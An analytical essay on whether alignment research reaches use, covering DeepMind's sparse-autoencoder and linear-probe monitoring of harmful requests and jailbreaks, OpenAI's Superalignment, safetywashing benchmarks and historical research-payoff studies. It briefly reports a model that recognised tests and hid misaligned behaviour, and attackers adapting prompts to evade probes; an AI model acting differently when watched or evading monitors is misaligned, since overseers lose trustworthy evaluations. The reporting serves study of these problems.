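
### The test on harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported how the team had tried to use them for a practical task. They wanted to detect when a user was asking for something harmful, even if the request included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round a model's safeguards.

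Smith and colleagues compared SAEs with a linear probe, one of the simplest kinds of detector. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the request if the total is high enough. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on labelled examples. Smith and colleagues thought the probe would be hard to beat on familiar data, since it can use any pattern in the activation. They hoped SAEs would do better on unfamiliar data, because a detector limited to a few meaningful components should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

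Both kinds of detector were trained on 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. The training data also included four jailbreaks. Some examples contained harmful-looking text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by reacting to nasty language. The final test used 3,850 examples from other collections, including two jailbreaks and two types of innocent request about harmful-looking text that neither detector had seen in training.

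The linear probe ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one about 99.9% of the time on unfamiliar examples. A detector that used a single SAE component couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 components, it did well on familiar data but distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

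The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's rebuilt activations instead of the originals. This lowered the probes' scores by only about 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The SAE apparently discarded information that mattered most when the data changed.

The comparison was a little unfair to SAEs. Smith and colleagues had noticed while inspecting the SAE's components that only their harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have identified those examples by their question marks. They fixed this before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited from a correction found using the SAE. They thought they could probably have found the problem without SAEs, as another group had done with similar problems.

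Marks, the Anthropic researcher who defended starting with RLHF, thought the result counted against using any interpretability tool for this job, not against SAEs in particular. He argued that even a perfect SAE might have lost, because harmful intent may not depend on a small set of concepts. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that SAEs ought to be useful for tasks people care about, and that this was one of them. Marks has a good point about how to interpret the experiment scientifically. But a company deciding what to fund mainly needs to know whether SAEs beat the cheap alternative, and in this test they didn't.

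### Why the team moved on

Nanda said this test was only one of several reasons. Other groups had also found that simpler methods outperformed SAEs. Peng and colleagues describe two such findings, one from a comparison of detectors on 113 classification tasks and the other from a test of SAEs on 500 concepts. Asking a model to mention a particular concept worked better than turning up an SAE component. SAEs also missed some concepts and distorted others. Nanda found the few successes rather niche or contrived, and thought a really powerful tool would not have needed such a long search for good uses.

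*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets out the more general lesson the team had drawn by the start of December 2025, which was to pick tasks with measurable results and try the simplest methods first, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team regretted judging its SAEs mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few components. It had improved those scores during 2024 without knowing how useful the improvements were. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given that week, Nanda (2025) said he hadn't learned much in the first half of that year.

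The DeepMind team's favourite example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found none, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Its researchers then took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to about 8 percent. According to the DeepMind team, SAEs did no better than this crude subtraction, despite the work that had gone into them.

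The team changed direction partly out of disappointment, but also because it wanted research that would be useful within about ten years and because newer models had given it more interesting behaviour to study. Changing priorities therefore played some part even in this case, the clearest example of a company testing an agenda and finding that it fell short.

Later evidence made the decision look better. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and measured how many of those directions SAEs recovered. In the more realistic version of the experiment, three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent, even though their rebuilt activations captured 71 percent of the variation in the originals. The fourth design recovered 43 percent.

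Nobody knows the true directions in real language models, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had some parts fixed at, or held close to, random values. The ordinary SAEs scored higher than the partly random ones for interpretability (0.90 to 0.87) and for detecting concepts (0.72 to 0.69), but lower for making targeted edits to a model's knowledge (0.72 to 0.73).

If standard scores barely distinguish a fully trained SAE from a partly random one, the field had been using poor measures of progress, as the DeepMind team had come to suspect. These results don't show that SAEs learn nothing, because one of the three random versions could still move each direction by up to 37 degrees from its starting point, which leaves a fair amount of room for learning.

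### What SAEs are still good for

Peng and colleagues think critics have tested SAEs on the wrong jobs. Most of the failures involve a concept chosen in advance, such as harmful intent. SAEs unsurprisingly lose there, since a rebuilt activation can't contain more information than the original. The successes involve finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for. A researcher might ask why people click on some news headlines and not others, or what a model is planning after it has written the first line of a poem. A linear probe is little help with such questions, because someone has to decide what it should detect.

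Nanda makes much the same distinction, and it fits the evidence well. However, the case for SAEs as discovery tools rests on fewer comparisons with rival methods than the case against them as detectors. Marks mentions that in one of his studies, where researchers had to uncover a model's hidden goal, searching the training data was a good alternative to using SAEs.

Google DeepMind also kept making SAEs. In December 2025, it released *Gemma Scope 2*, a free collection of SAEs and similar tools for its Gemma 3 models. One component responds to the language of online scams, including the words "Nigerian Prince" (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, the company told reporters that it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters to produce the collection.

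The Google DeepMind team said that it was cutting back research on improving SAEs but would keep them as a tool, so it would be misleading to list SAEs as an agenda the company abandoned in 2025. In a count of successes and failures, SAEs belong somewhere in between. Researchers use them, but no one has shown that they earn a company money, and a much simpler method was good enough in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

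### The linear probe becomes a product

Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the linear probe had done, and suggested that companies could use such probes to monitor models cheaply. Google soon began using probes to look for requests for help with cyberattacks. In January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their work had guided the successful launch of these probes in public versions of Gemini. Four people, including Nanda, worked on both this paper and the SAE report.

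A probe needs little compute because it reuses activations the model already produces. The researchers estimated that it uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have a language model check each request. They got the lowest error rate by using the probe for clear cases and a language model for the uncertain 8 percent, although the margins of error were wide.

Their work also suggests that the near-perfect score of 0.999 was too optimistic. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, where averaging can hide a brief harmful passage. The researchers improved the results by designing probes that focus on the most suspicious part of a prompt, but attackers who keep adapting their prompts can still often get past them.

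The SAE project may have led Google to use these probes a little sooner, because the failed comparison showed the team how good they were. It probably contributed little more than that, since linear probes date from 2016 and other researchers were already studying them as a low-compute way to catch misuse.

### Superalignment and the missing computing power

OpenAI's Superalignment team did not last long enough for its main ideas to be tested in this way. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the team in July 2023, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The team aimed within four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. It planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a vast amount of computing power. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over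 the next four years".

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other teams. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024, in Fortune) reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. Kahn's half-dozen anonymous sources said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

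The promise was so vague that OpenAI could have argued that it hadn't yet broken its word. One source said that nobody had told the team whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI had also pledged the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment, and said that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI kept refusing requests from the team it had called its "chief basic research bet", and then closed it, so the team's research did not get much of a chance.

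Internal politics seem to have mattered too. In November 2023 Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and after Altman was reinstated, Sutskever never returned to work. Most of Kahn's sources on this point said the team's access to chips got worse from then on, while one said it had been bad from the start. Several thought only Sutskever had had enough influence to win the argument over chips. After the closure, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach to safety that put more weight on testing models under development. They may have lost faith in the team's plan, but neither cited an experiment that had gone badly.

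### Weak teachers and strong students

The team's best-known experiment is a reasonable guide to how promising the work was. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) investigated what would happen when people have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. Since no such systems existed, the researchers used a weak AI model in place of the people and a strong one in place of the future AI.

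They trained the weak model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples, mistakes included. The strong model learned from those labels. For comparison, the researchers also trained a copy of the strong model on correct answers, to see the best it could do. They measured success as the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student recovered:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

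If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent, and the ceiling is 90 percent, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that only copied its teacher, including the mistakes, would recover none of it.

The student models nearly always outperformed their teachers. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the weakest teacher, they recovered only about 25 percent, but the researchers raised this to nearly 80 percent by rewarding the student for keeping its confident answers when they differed from the teacher's. The hope is that a strong model can already produce the right answer and needs the teacher only to show it what the task is.

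Results for chess puzzles were mixed. The weakest teachers gave almost no benefit, though a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one, worked better than a single big step. The method did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, a task based on the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. On that task, students usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent.

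That last result matters most for the commercial case. Burns and colleagues pointed out that a company could use a good method straight away to train its current models with weaker and presumably cheaper supervision. Yet the method performed worst on the task closest to OpenAI's product. The experiment may also have been easier than the real problem, since the strong models had learned from text by people who could do these tasks well. The researchers presented their methods as proofs of concept and didn't recommend using them in products.

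It was a respectable first result for an agenda only five months old, and it left plenty to do. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas. We can't tell whether those ideas would have worked. The agenda should still be counted as one that didn't reach use at OpenAI. But if the question is how much companies get back per dollar spent, an under-resourced agenda should count for less than a well-funded one that failed, because it cost less.

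Anthropic, a competitor, has continued the research. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it describes giving the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which is close to what the Superalignment team had planned. As a baseline, two human researchers had spent a week improving methods based on those of Burns and colleagues (2023) and recovered 23 percent of the gap. After another five days and a combined 800 hours, the copies of Claude had recovered 97 percent, at a cost of about $18,000.

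Claude's best method also recovered 94 percent of the gap on mathematics and 47 percent on coding. But when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's normal training system, they found no statistically significant improvement. They didn't consider this result conclusive, because they had tried only one method and scored it simply. In August 2026 Anthropic released a follow-up in which Claude trained models to do better on public safety benchmarks.

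Anthropic has not reported using any of this to build a released model. If it eventually does, the agenda will have reached use years after the company that started it closed the team. That would be encouraging for the field, but much less so for a finance director who wants the company that pays for the research to earn the return.

### Closures that weren't failed research

OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and had closed it by February 2026. The team's job was to promote the company's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its seven members moved to other teams, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". The closure is not evidence about how often alignment research turns into products, because the team, despite its name, had no research agenda that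 could have succeeded or failed.

OpenAI's Preparedness team did technical work, assessing whether models could cause catastrophes and designing ways to contain them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company broke up the team at the end of July. OpenAI denies disbanding it, saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI denied it.

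In both accounts, specialists in different areas continue the work, so the dispute is mostly over whether a team still exists. According to TNW, spreading the work out may make it easier for specialists to get a warning acted on, because they sit with the engineers, but no single team then sees all the risks together. Either way, OpenAI was still assessing its models in early August, when it slowed the development of its next one after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a threshold the company called critical.

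Preparedness would therefore be a bad example of research that wasn't useful in practice. OpenAI used Preparedness assessments to help check its models, and moving the people who carry them out doesn't change that. Much of the work also concerned dangers that current models already posed, so it was only partly speculative.

### Agendas that ended quietly

Many research agendas end without a closure to report. In 2017 Leike and others at DeepMind published AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of tiny computer games for testing whether AI agents behave safely. In one, an agent has to reach a goal without pushing a box into a corner where nobody can get it out. Two years later, Achiam, Dario Amodei and a third researcher at OpenAI released Safety Gym, in which simulated robots try to complete tasks without running into hazards.

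Neither became a well-known part of how companies build or check chatbots. OpenAI archived Safety Gym's code and said not to expect updates, and researchers at Peking University later built a successor. This suggests that OpenAI no longer thought the software worth maintaining, but it doesn't show that the idea had failed. A benchmark can become outdated after serving its purpose, and the companies were shifting their attention at the time from agents that play games to language models. Researchers also leave, as Amodei did the year after Safety Gym came out, and may continue working on an idea elsewhere under another name.

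Even the SAE result might easily have gone unpublished. Smith and colleagues released it as informal notes because they didn't think the material suited a paper. If they hadn't released it, outsiders would have seen a busy year of SAE research in 2024 and a huge release of new SAEs at the end of 2025, and could reasonably have concluded that the agenda was going well.

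## How much useful work was called alignment research only afterwards?

Relabelled projects add false successes to the count, so it matters how many of the field's successes began as something else.

Critics of the success story often suspect that much of the useful work was called alignment research only afterwards, but the suspicion can mean three things. The first is strict relabelling, where nobody used the alignment label until after the success. For example, it would be relabelling to call TAMER an early triumph of alignment research, because Knox and Stone were looking for an easier way to teach machines. The second, which is more innocent, is mixed motives, where researchers may worry about future AI and also want a better product, and say so from the start. Their work is a real success for alignment research, but a poor guide to whether speculative research produces useful results.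 The third is that a company may make a model more capable and report the improvement as a gain in safety. This can happen whatever the original motive was, and it confuses a more useful model with a safer one.

The research systems WebGPT from OpenAI, Sparrow from DeepMind and an early Anthropic assistant are good test cases because their makers described them in papers published before ChatGPT came out, when nobody knew how valuable chatbots would become.

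### Three systems from before ChatGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web. The model typed commands to search Bing, follow links and quote passages, then wrote an answer with references. People preferred its answers 56 percent of the time over those of contractors using the same browser, and 69 percent of the time over the top-voted answers on Reddit.

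The paper's introduction presents this as a problem in language processing. Nakano and colleagues thought that systems giving paragraph-length answers could become one of the main ways people learn about the world, and any search company might share the aim of building one. The alignment concerns come later in the paper. Answers included references so that labellers could check the claims without doing their own research. The researchers worried that a more capable model would cherry-pick convincing sources, and suggested debate as a remedy. They also credited Christiano and Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, with suggesting the project.

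Both motives were in writing almost a year before ChatGPT. In *What just happened?*, Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, remembers Schulman explaining that WebGPT was an alignment project because models that could look things up would be more honest. A member of OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team replied that they had argued at the time that this was obviously a bad justification. Both were recalling these discussions in 2026, but their accounts agree that people at OpenAI were already discussing WebGPT as alignment work, even if some of them thought they shouldn't.

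Ngo believes ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. A researcher who was on the team around that time described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web", with the question-and-answer format and RLHF already in place. This fits Schulman's account of how the chatbot began, though WebGPT's best version did not use reinforcement learning. It generated 64 answers and used a reward model to choose one, and adding reinforcement learning to this method helped little.

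Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) named its alignment aim in the title and defined an aligned AI as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". The researchers first gave language models a long prompt made of 14 invented conversations with a good assistant, which improved the models' behaviour with little or no loss of performance in the large ones. They also found that training a model to rank answers often worked much better than training it to imitate good ones, which was useful to anyone planning to use RLHF.

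They built an assistant because alignment researchers had lacked a capable, general-purpose system to study. They expected to learn something even if they failed, since persistent failure would expose the hardest problems and strengthen the case for caution. They conceded that their comparisons of training methods might also help people improve AI "without regard for safety". Ngo calls this assistant the predecessor of Claude.

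Ngo objects that Anthropic was inventing a new kind of system to have something to align, rather than making an existing product safer. Askell and colleagues more or less say so themselves, so this isn't evidence of relabelling. The objection does show how broad their definition of alignment was. An assistant that does its tasks well is more helpful, so almost any improvement to it could count as progress on alignment.

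*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot that answered questions using evidence from Google searches. The researchers gave Sparrow 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. They asked people to trick it into breaking a particular rule, then used the results to train a model to spot violations. After training, people managed to trick Sparrow in 8 percent of attempts. When Sparrow cited evidence for a factual answer, the evidence supported the answer 78 percent of the time. The researchers also found that their methods could make some biases worse.

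Glaese and colleagues' immediate aim with Sparrow was a more helpful, correct and harmless chatbot. But they said they had chosen dialogue partly to gain experience for a later goal, using AI to help people supervise other AI by talking through the evidence. As an example, they described their own disagreement over Sparrow's answer to a user who wanted help finding a boyfriend. One researcher complained that Sparrow had assumed the user was female, a second corrected the first, and a third noticed a different flaw that both had missed. They thought a capable AI could eventually make such corrections.

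Ngo says that Sparrow was important for the development of Gemini. He quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as saying "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot", but this doesn't show what Gemini took from Sparrow. Hassabis also recalled expecting the project to fail because the method seemed too easy. If he remembers this correctly, he didn't see Sparrow as a safe commercial bet, which counts slightly against the idea that it was product work labelled as alignment research.

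None of the three is a case of strict relabelling, but they weren't speculative research either. Language models were already giving false, unhelpful and offensive answers, and a system that answers questions has an obvious commercial use. An advocate can fairly count all three as alignment research that proved useful but, like constitutional training, they are weak evidence about whether speculative research does.

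### How far the label can stretch

Ngo's argument applies well beyond these three systems. He thinks the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research, which makes AI systems more capable, has "lost most of its meaning". Alignment researchers had hoped to advance alignment faster than capabilities, and increasingly chose projects based on their expected consequences. Ngo thinks this made it too easy to find a safety argument for work people wanted to do for other reasons.

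In a reply to a reader, he gave a deliberately simplified history of how this happened. In his early theoretical work, Christiano tried to solve the hard parts of alignment directly. RLHF was supposed to enable more such work, and larger language models were supposed to enable better work on RLHF. At each step, people came to see the new activity as a central example of alignment research, until the label covered much of what a company trying to build the most capable AI would have done anyway.

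According to Ngo, Dario Amodei justified scaling up OpenAI's language models largely by saying it would help alignment research. Ngo cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, in which Amodei says in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". If that justification were enough to make a project alignment research, GPT-3 would be one of the field's greatest commercial successes. But including it would make the success story much less useful to a company deciding whether to fund alignment research, because that company isn't deciding whether to train a larger model.

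Ngo is well placed to describe what people at DeepMind and OpenAI said, but much of his account is from memory or second-hand. This includes Schulman's case for WebGPT, the history of ChatGPT's code, and colleagues' claims that language models were a safer route to advanced AI than DeepMind's approach. He also wrongly criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back a paper on how language models improve with scale. He withdrew the criticism after readers told him that the paper had been held back for about six months, and explained that he had been guessing from Amodei's role as senior author. He also described the large model that lost to the small InstructGPT model as having supervised fine-tuning, when it was plain GPT-3. Neither error undermines his main argument, but they are a good reason to prefer documents written at the time.

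Ngo's most serious charge is that many of the safety arguments were rationalisations. As evidence, he says the early RLHF papers differ little from what a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have produced. That may be true, but people can run the same experiment for different reasons. One reader pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field and a harsh critic of most work in it, had approved of OpenAI's early RLHF research. Another clarified that Yudkowsky meant the later summarisation paper, and had liked that the researchers foresaw how their method would fail under too much optimisation pressure and measured it. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been "a reasonable bet at the time".

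### Measuring capability gains that pass for safety

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) studied the confusion between safety and capability without relying on anyone's memory. The paper uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability improvements as safety improvements. To find out how easily this could happen, it measured whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable.

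The researchers collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled each test to have the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. If Bᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on test j, and wⱼ is the weight on that test, then

capability score of model i = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂

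This one number captured about 71 percent of the variation in the models' results. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose a safety benchmark ranks five models in the same order as capability does, except that the second and third swap places. Two models then have a d of 1, and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1.

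The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly measures little that they don't. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. They scored every benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
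| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers in conversation that an AI judge rates highly | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that members of the public prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 0.33 |
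| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. A company could improve its scores on those just by training a larger model, then report the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues accuse Google DeepMind of making this kind of mistake when it reported scores on part of a bias test as a measure of safety. The questions in that part state the facts needed to answer them, and the test's makers had included them only for comparison. Scores on these questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

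People's preference for Sparrow's answers is weak evidence that it was safe, because people also tend to prefer more capable models. Its resistance to attempts to make it break rules is better evidence, since more capable models in the study were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak.

WebGPT is a harder case. Its answers to TruthfulQA were true 75 percent of the time, and both true and informative 54 percent of the time. It beat plain GPT-3 models of the same size, so size can't explain the improvement, although access to a search engine explains some of it. Among the plain GPT-3 models, larger ones weren't better at giving true and informative answers. So although TruthfulQA scores correlate highly with capability, WebGPT's improvement may not have been just a capability gain. A benchmark may measure something separate from capability in one generation of models and mostly capability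 in a later one, though the two studies used different versions of this test.

The study's figure of about half applies to benchmarks, not to research projects. Ren and colleagues left out areas without well-established benchmarks, such as research into how models work internally. The models they studied are also from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may differ for today's models.

The more important limit for the success story is that a correlation can't show why anyone began a piece of research. RLHF makes people like a model's answers more, and people like capable models, but that doesn't show what Christiano wanted in 2017. Ren and colleagues suggest that capability work gets called safety research because companies want to look responsible, researchers want grants meant for safety, and readers may assume that anything from a safety team is safety research. These explanations are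 plausible, but the study measured test scores, not motives.

### Relabelling in the other direction

Ren and colleagues also report that people increasingly use "scalable oversight" to mean giving models feedback on their reasoning steps and improving their mathematics. If they are right, this is closer to strict relabelling than any of the three chatbots, because it extends an alignment label to useful work with doubtful links to the 2018 proposals.

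But they also describe many scalable-oversight methods as repackaged capabilities research, partly because researchers test them on benchmarks such as QuALITY. Ngo likewise expects that work on grading answers that are hard to check will mostly make current models more capable, but won't be good enough to supervise much stronger ones. They and Ngo may be right about the effects, but Christiano, Irving and Leike proposed their methods for safety reasons, and a later commercial use wouldn't change that.

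If critics reclassify every alignment method as capabilities research once it becomes useful, alignment research can never be counted as useful. Suppose two agendas out of twenty reach use. If critics reclassify both, the success rate falls from 10 percent to zero out of eighteen, although the research hasn't changed. This is as bad a mistake as counting successes that were never alignment research.

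In his reply to Ngo, Marks says he thinks progress on alignment is bound to make AI more valuable commercially, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. He agrees with Ngo that the line between alignment and capabilities isn't a natural one, but he doesn't think alignment work is bad just because it has sped up capabilities.

Marks must be right, at least when counting payoffs, that usefulness doesn't disqualify safety research, since use is one of the things being counted. RLHF has a particularly good claim to be called alignment research because its developers publicly stated their alignment motive in 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT.

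Marks also conceded that alignment work on commercial models is often interchangeable with capabilities work, in that a company can assign people to it who aren't mainly motivated by safety. This matters for funding decisions because, if he is right, the company could have had some of the benefit without a separate alignment programme. The work would still be alignment research, but it would have made less difference, compared with what would have happened anyway, than its commercial value suggests.

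### Sorting projects by what people wrote at the time

A fairer way to decide which projects count as alignment research would be to use only papers, proposals and grant applications written before the method reached a product. Someone would remove the names of the people, the company and the method, then give the documents to readers who don't know the outcome.

The readers would check whether the researchers said they were worried about AI systems more capable than those of the time, and whether they described a commercial use or a problem that products already had. A project with only the worry about future systems would count as speculative, and one with both would count as mixed. A project with neither a concern about future systems nor any other stated aim of making AI behave as intended wouldn't count as alignment research. Nobody would look up whether a project had succeeded until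 it had been classified. Failed projects would go through the same process, so that a vague paragraph about safety counted as much in a forgotten paper as in a famous one.

WebGPT, Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant would probably count as mixed. Someone who read only the introduction to the WebGPT paper might exclude it, so readers would need to read the whole document. They might disagree about the 2017 paper on RLHF, which discusses both misaligned AI and household robots. It would therefore help to have several readers classify each project and to report how often they agreed.

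The hardest part would be keeping the readers from knowing the outcome. Anyone who knows the field will recognise RLHF from a description, and so will a language model trained on recent text. People from neighbouring fields could be the readers, perhaps with paraphrased documents, but some would still guess the outcome.

Published papers are also written after the results are known. Nakano and colleagues already knew that WebGPT had beaten its human contractors when they wrote about its implications. OpenAI's original project proposal would be better evidence of why it began the work, but companies rarely publish their proposals.

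Researchers can also exaggerate their concern about safety at the start, especially when applying for safety funding. A dated document can prove that the label came before the success, but not that the writer was sincere. This matters less to a finance director than to Ngo, because companies have to choose among proposals without knowing for certain what motivates the applicants. The most useful success rate for a company is therefore the rate among projects that looked like alignment research when someone asked for the money.

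## What payoff rates do fields with fuller records report?

Medicine and weapons research have much longer records than alignment research, and people have studied them in two ways. Some studies start with successful inventions and trace them back to the research behind them. Others start with a batch of research and follow it forward to see how much succeeds. Only the second kind can give a base rate, but the first has greatly influenced arguments about funding.

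### Two agencies, two answers

In the 1960s two US government agencies investigated whether undirected science, which aims to expand knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem, leads to useful technology. They reached opposite conclusions. *Project Hindsight* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, covered 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris missile, two naval mines and a night-vision scope. Teams of scientists and engineers compared each system with the one it replaced, looked for new science or technology that explained the improvement, and traced it back to the people who had the idea. They documented 710 such contributions, which they called events. About 91 percent were technology and 9 percent were science. Only 0.3 percent, about two events, came from undirected science.

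The National Science Foundation, which pays for a great deal of undirected research, commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The study traced the histories of five innovations: the video tape recorder, the oral contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique for trapping unstable molecules in a frozen solid). It concluded that all five originated in "nonmission" research, its term for research without a practical goal. About 70 percent of the events in these histories were nonmission research.

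Part of the disagreement comes from how far back each study looked. Hindsight covered only work done after the Second World War, while TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. In the TRACES histories, 70 percent of the nonmission events had already happened 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38 percent of the events in research with a practical goal. A 20-year limit would have excluded most of the nonmission research and cut its share of all events from 70 percent to between 40 and 55 percent, still far above Hindsight's 0.3 percent.

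The choice of successes probably explains much of the remaining difference. The Defense Department chose weapons and counted only what was new since the previous model, which left out all the science that both models relied on. The National Science Foundation chose entirely new civilian inventions, and two of its five, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are tools for scientists. The researchers also sorted events differently, and each TRACES team decided for itself what counted as nonmission research.

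Each agency got results that suited it. In *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, Lane (2023) accuses the National Science Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit Hindsight. Scientists at the time were just as unhappy with the Defense Department. *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, a news item from the time, reports that federal officials thought Hindsight had no direct relevance to the usefulness of basic research in general. Hindsight's final report was largely consistent with that view. It warned that many important discoveries fell outside the period it covered and that it could not support any valid conclusion about the long-term value of undirected research.

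### What a study of successes leaves out

A funder cannot learn from either study how often research succeeds. Hindsight's final report states that "only successes were studied" and that failures are extremely difficult to define. Its example is the Navaho missile, which never went into service but produced a great deal of technology that other projects used. Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because the team learned how good linear probes were from the same test in which SAEs disappointed.

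Hindsight's investigators also found at least four cases in which researchers disagreed with their peers about the merit of an idea, moved elsewhere, found new funding and produced a dominant technology. They concluded that research needs many independent sources of funding, because a strict test of cost-effectiveness would probably have ended work on those ideas. That conclusion may be right, but a study of successful weapons would not include researchers who broke with their peers and turned out to be wrong, just as Denrell's seminar speaker said nothing about founders who persisted and failed.

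The tracing seems to have been fairly reliable. When two teams separately studied the same torpedo, the longer list of events included about 90 percent of those on the shorter one. Uneven reporting is a more serious worry. The team studying the Minuteman missile found that companies were happy to supply reports of their contributions, while government laboratories had often changed staff and lacked the records or the motivation to do the same. An AI company describing the origins of its own product has a similar incentive to report its contributions.

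A backward study can still compare different kinds of research if it also measures how much effort went into each. Hindsight did this for funding sources. Industry and other agencies supplied about 40 percent of the relevant research spending but funded less than 15 percent of the events, so the Defense Department got roughly four times as many events per dollar. This is unsurprising, since the department was funding research with weapons in mind. The comparison also doesn't show how many of the department's projects produced nothing useful.

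The US Army's later attempt had the same limitation. *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems* (Lyons, Chait and Long, 2006) repeated the exercise, again with systems that had entered service, including the Abrams tank and the Apache helicopter.

### The medical version

In 1976, the physiologist Julius Comroe and the anaesthetist Robert Dripps published medicine's best-known backward study. They started with advances in treating heart and lung disease and collected the research articles that experts judged essential to them. They reported that 41 percent of these articles described work done without a clinical aim, and that 62 percent described basic research. For decades, supporters of basic research cited these figures when asking for funding.

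*Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* (Greek and Greek, 2010) collects the main criticisms of Comroe and Dripps's survey. By some estimates, about half of the people surveyed did basic research themselves. The list of advances also omitted the discovery that smoking causes heart and lung disease, which did not come from a laboratory. Doctors in the field would probably have put it near the top.

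When Grant, Green and Mason tried to reproduce the result in 2003 with a revised method, they found that only 2 to 21 percent of the research was basic. They called the original study "not repeatable, reliable, or valid". Greek and Greek, who campaign against using animals in research, have a reason to welcome this verdict, but Ioannidis also notes in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (2006) that others have challenged the original study's methods and conclusions. The new range is wide, which suggests that the answer depends heavily on how researchers choose the articles and define "basic".

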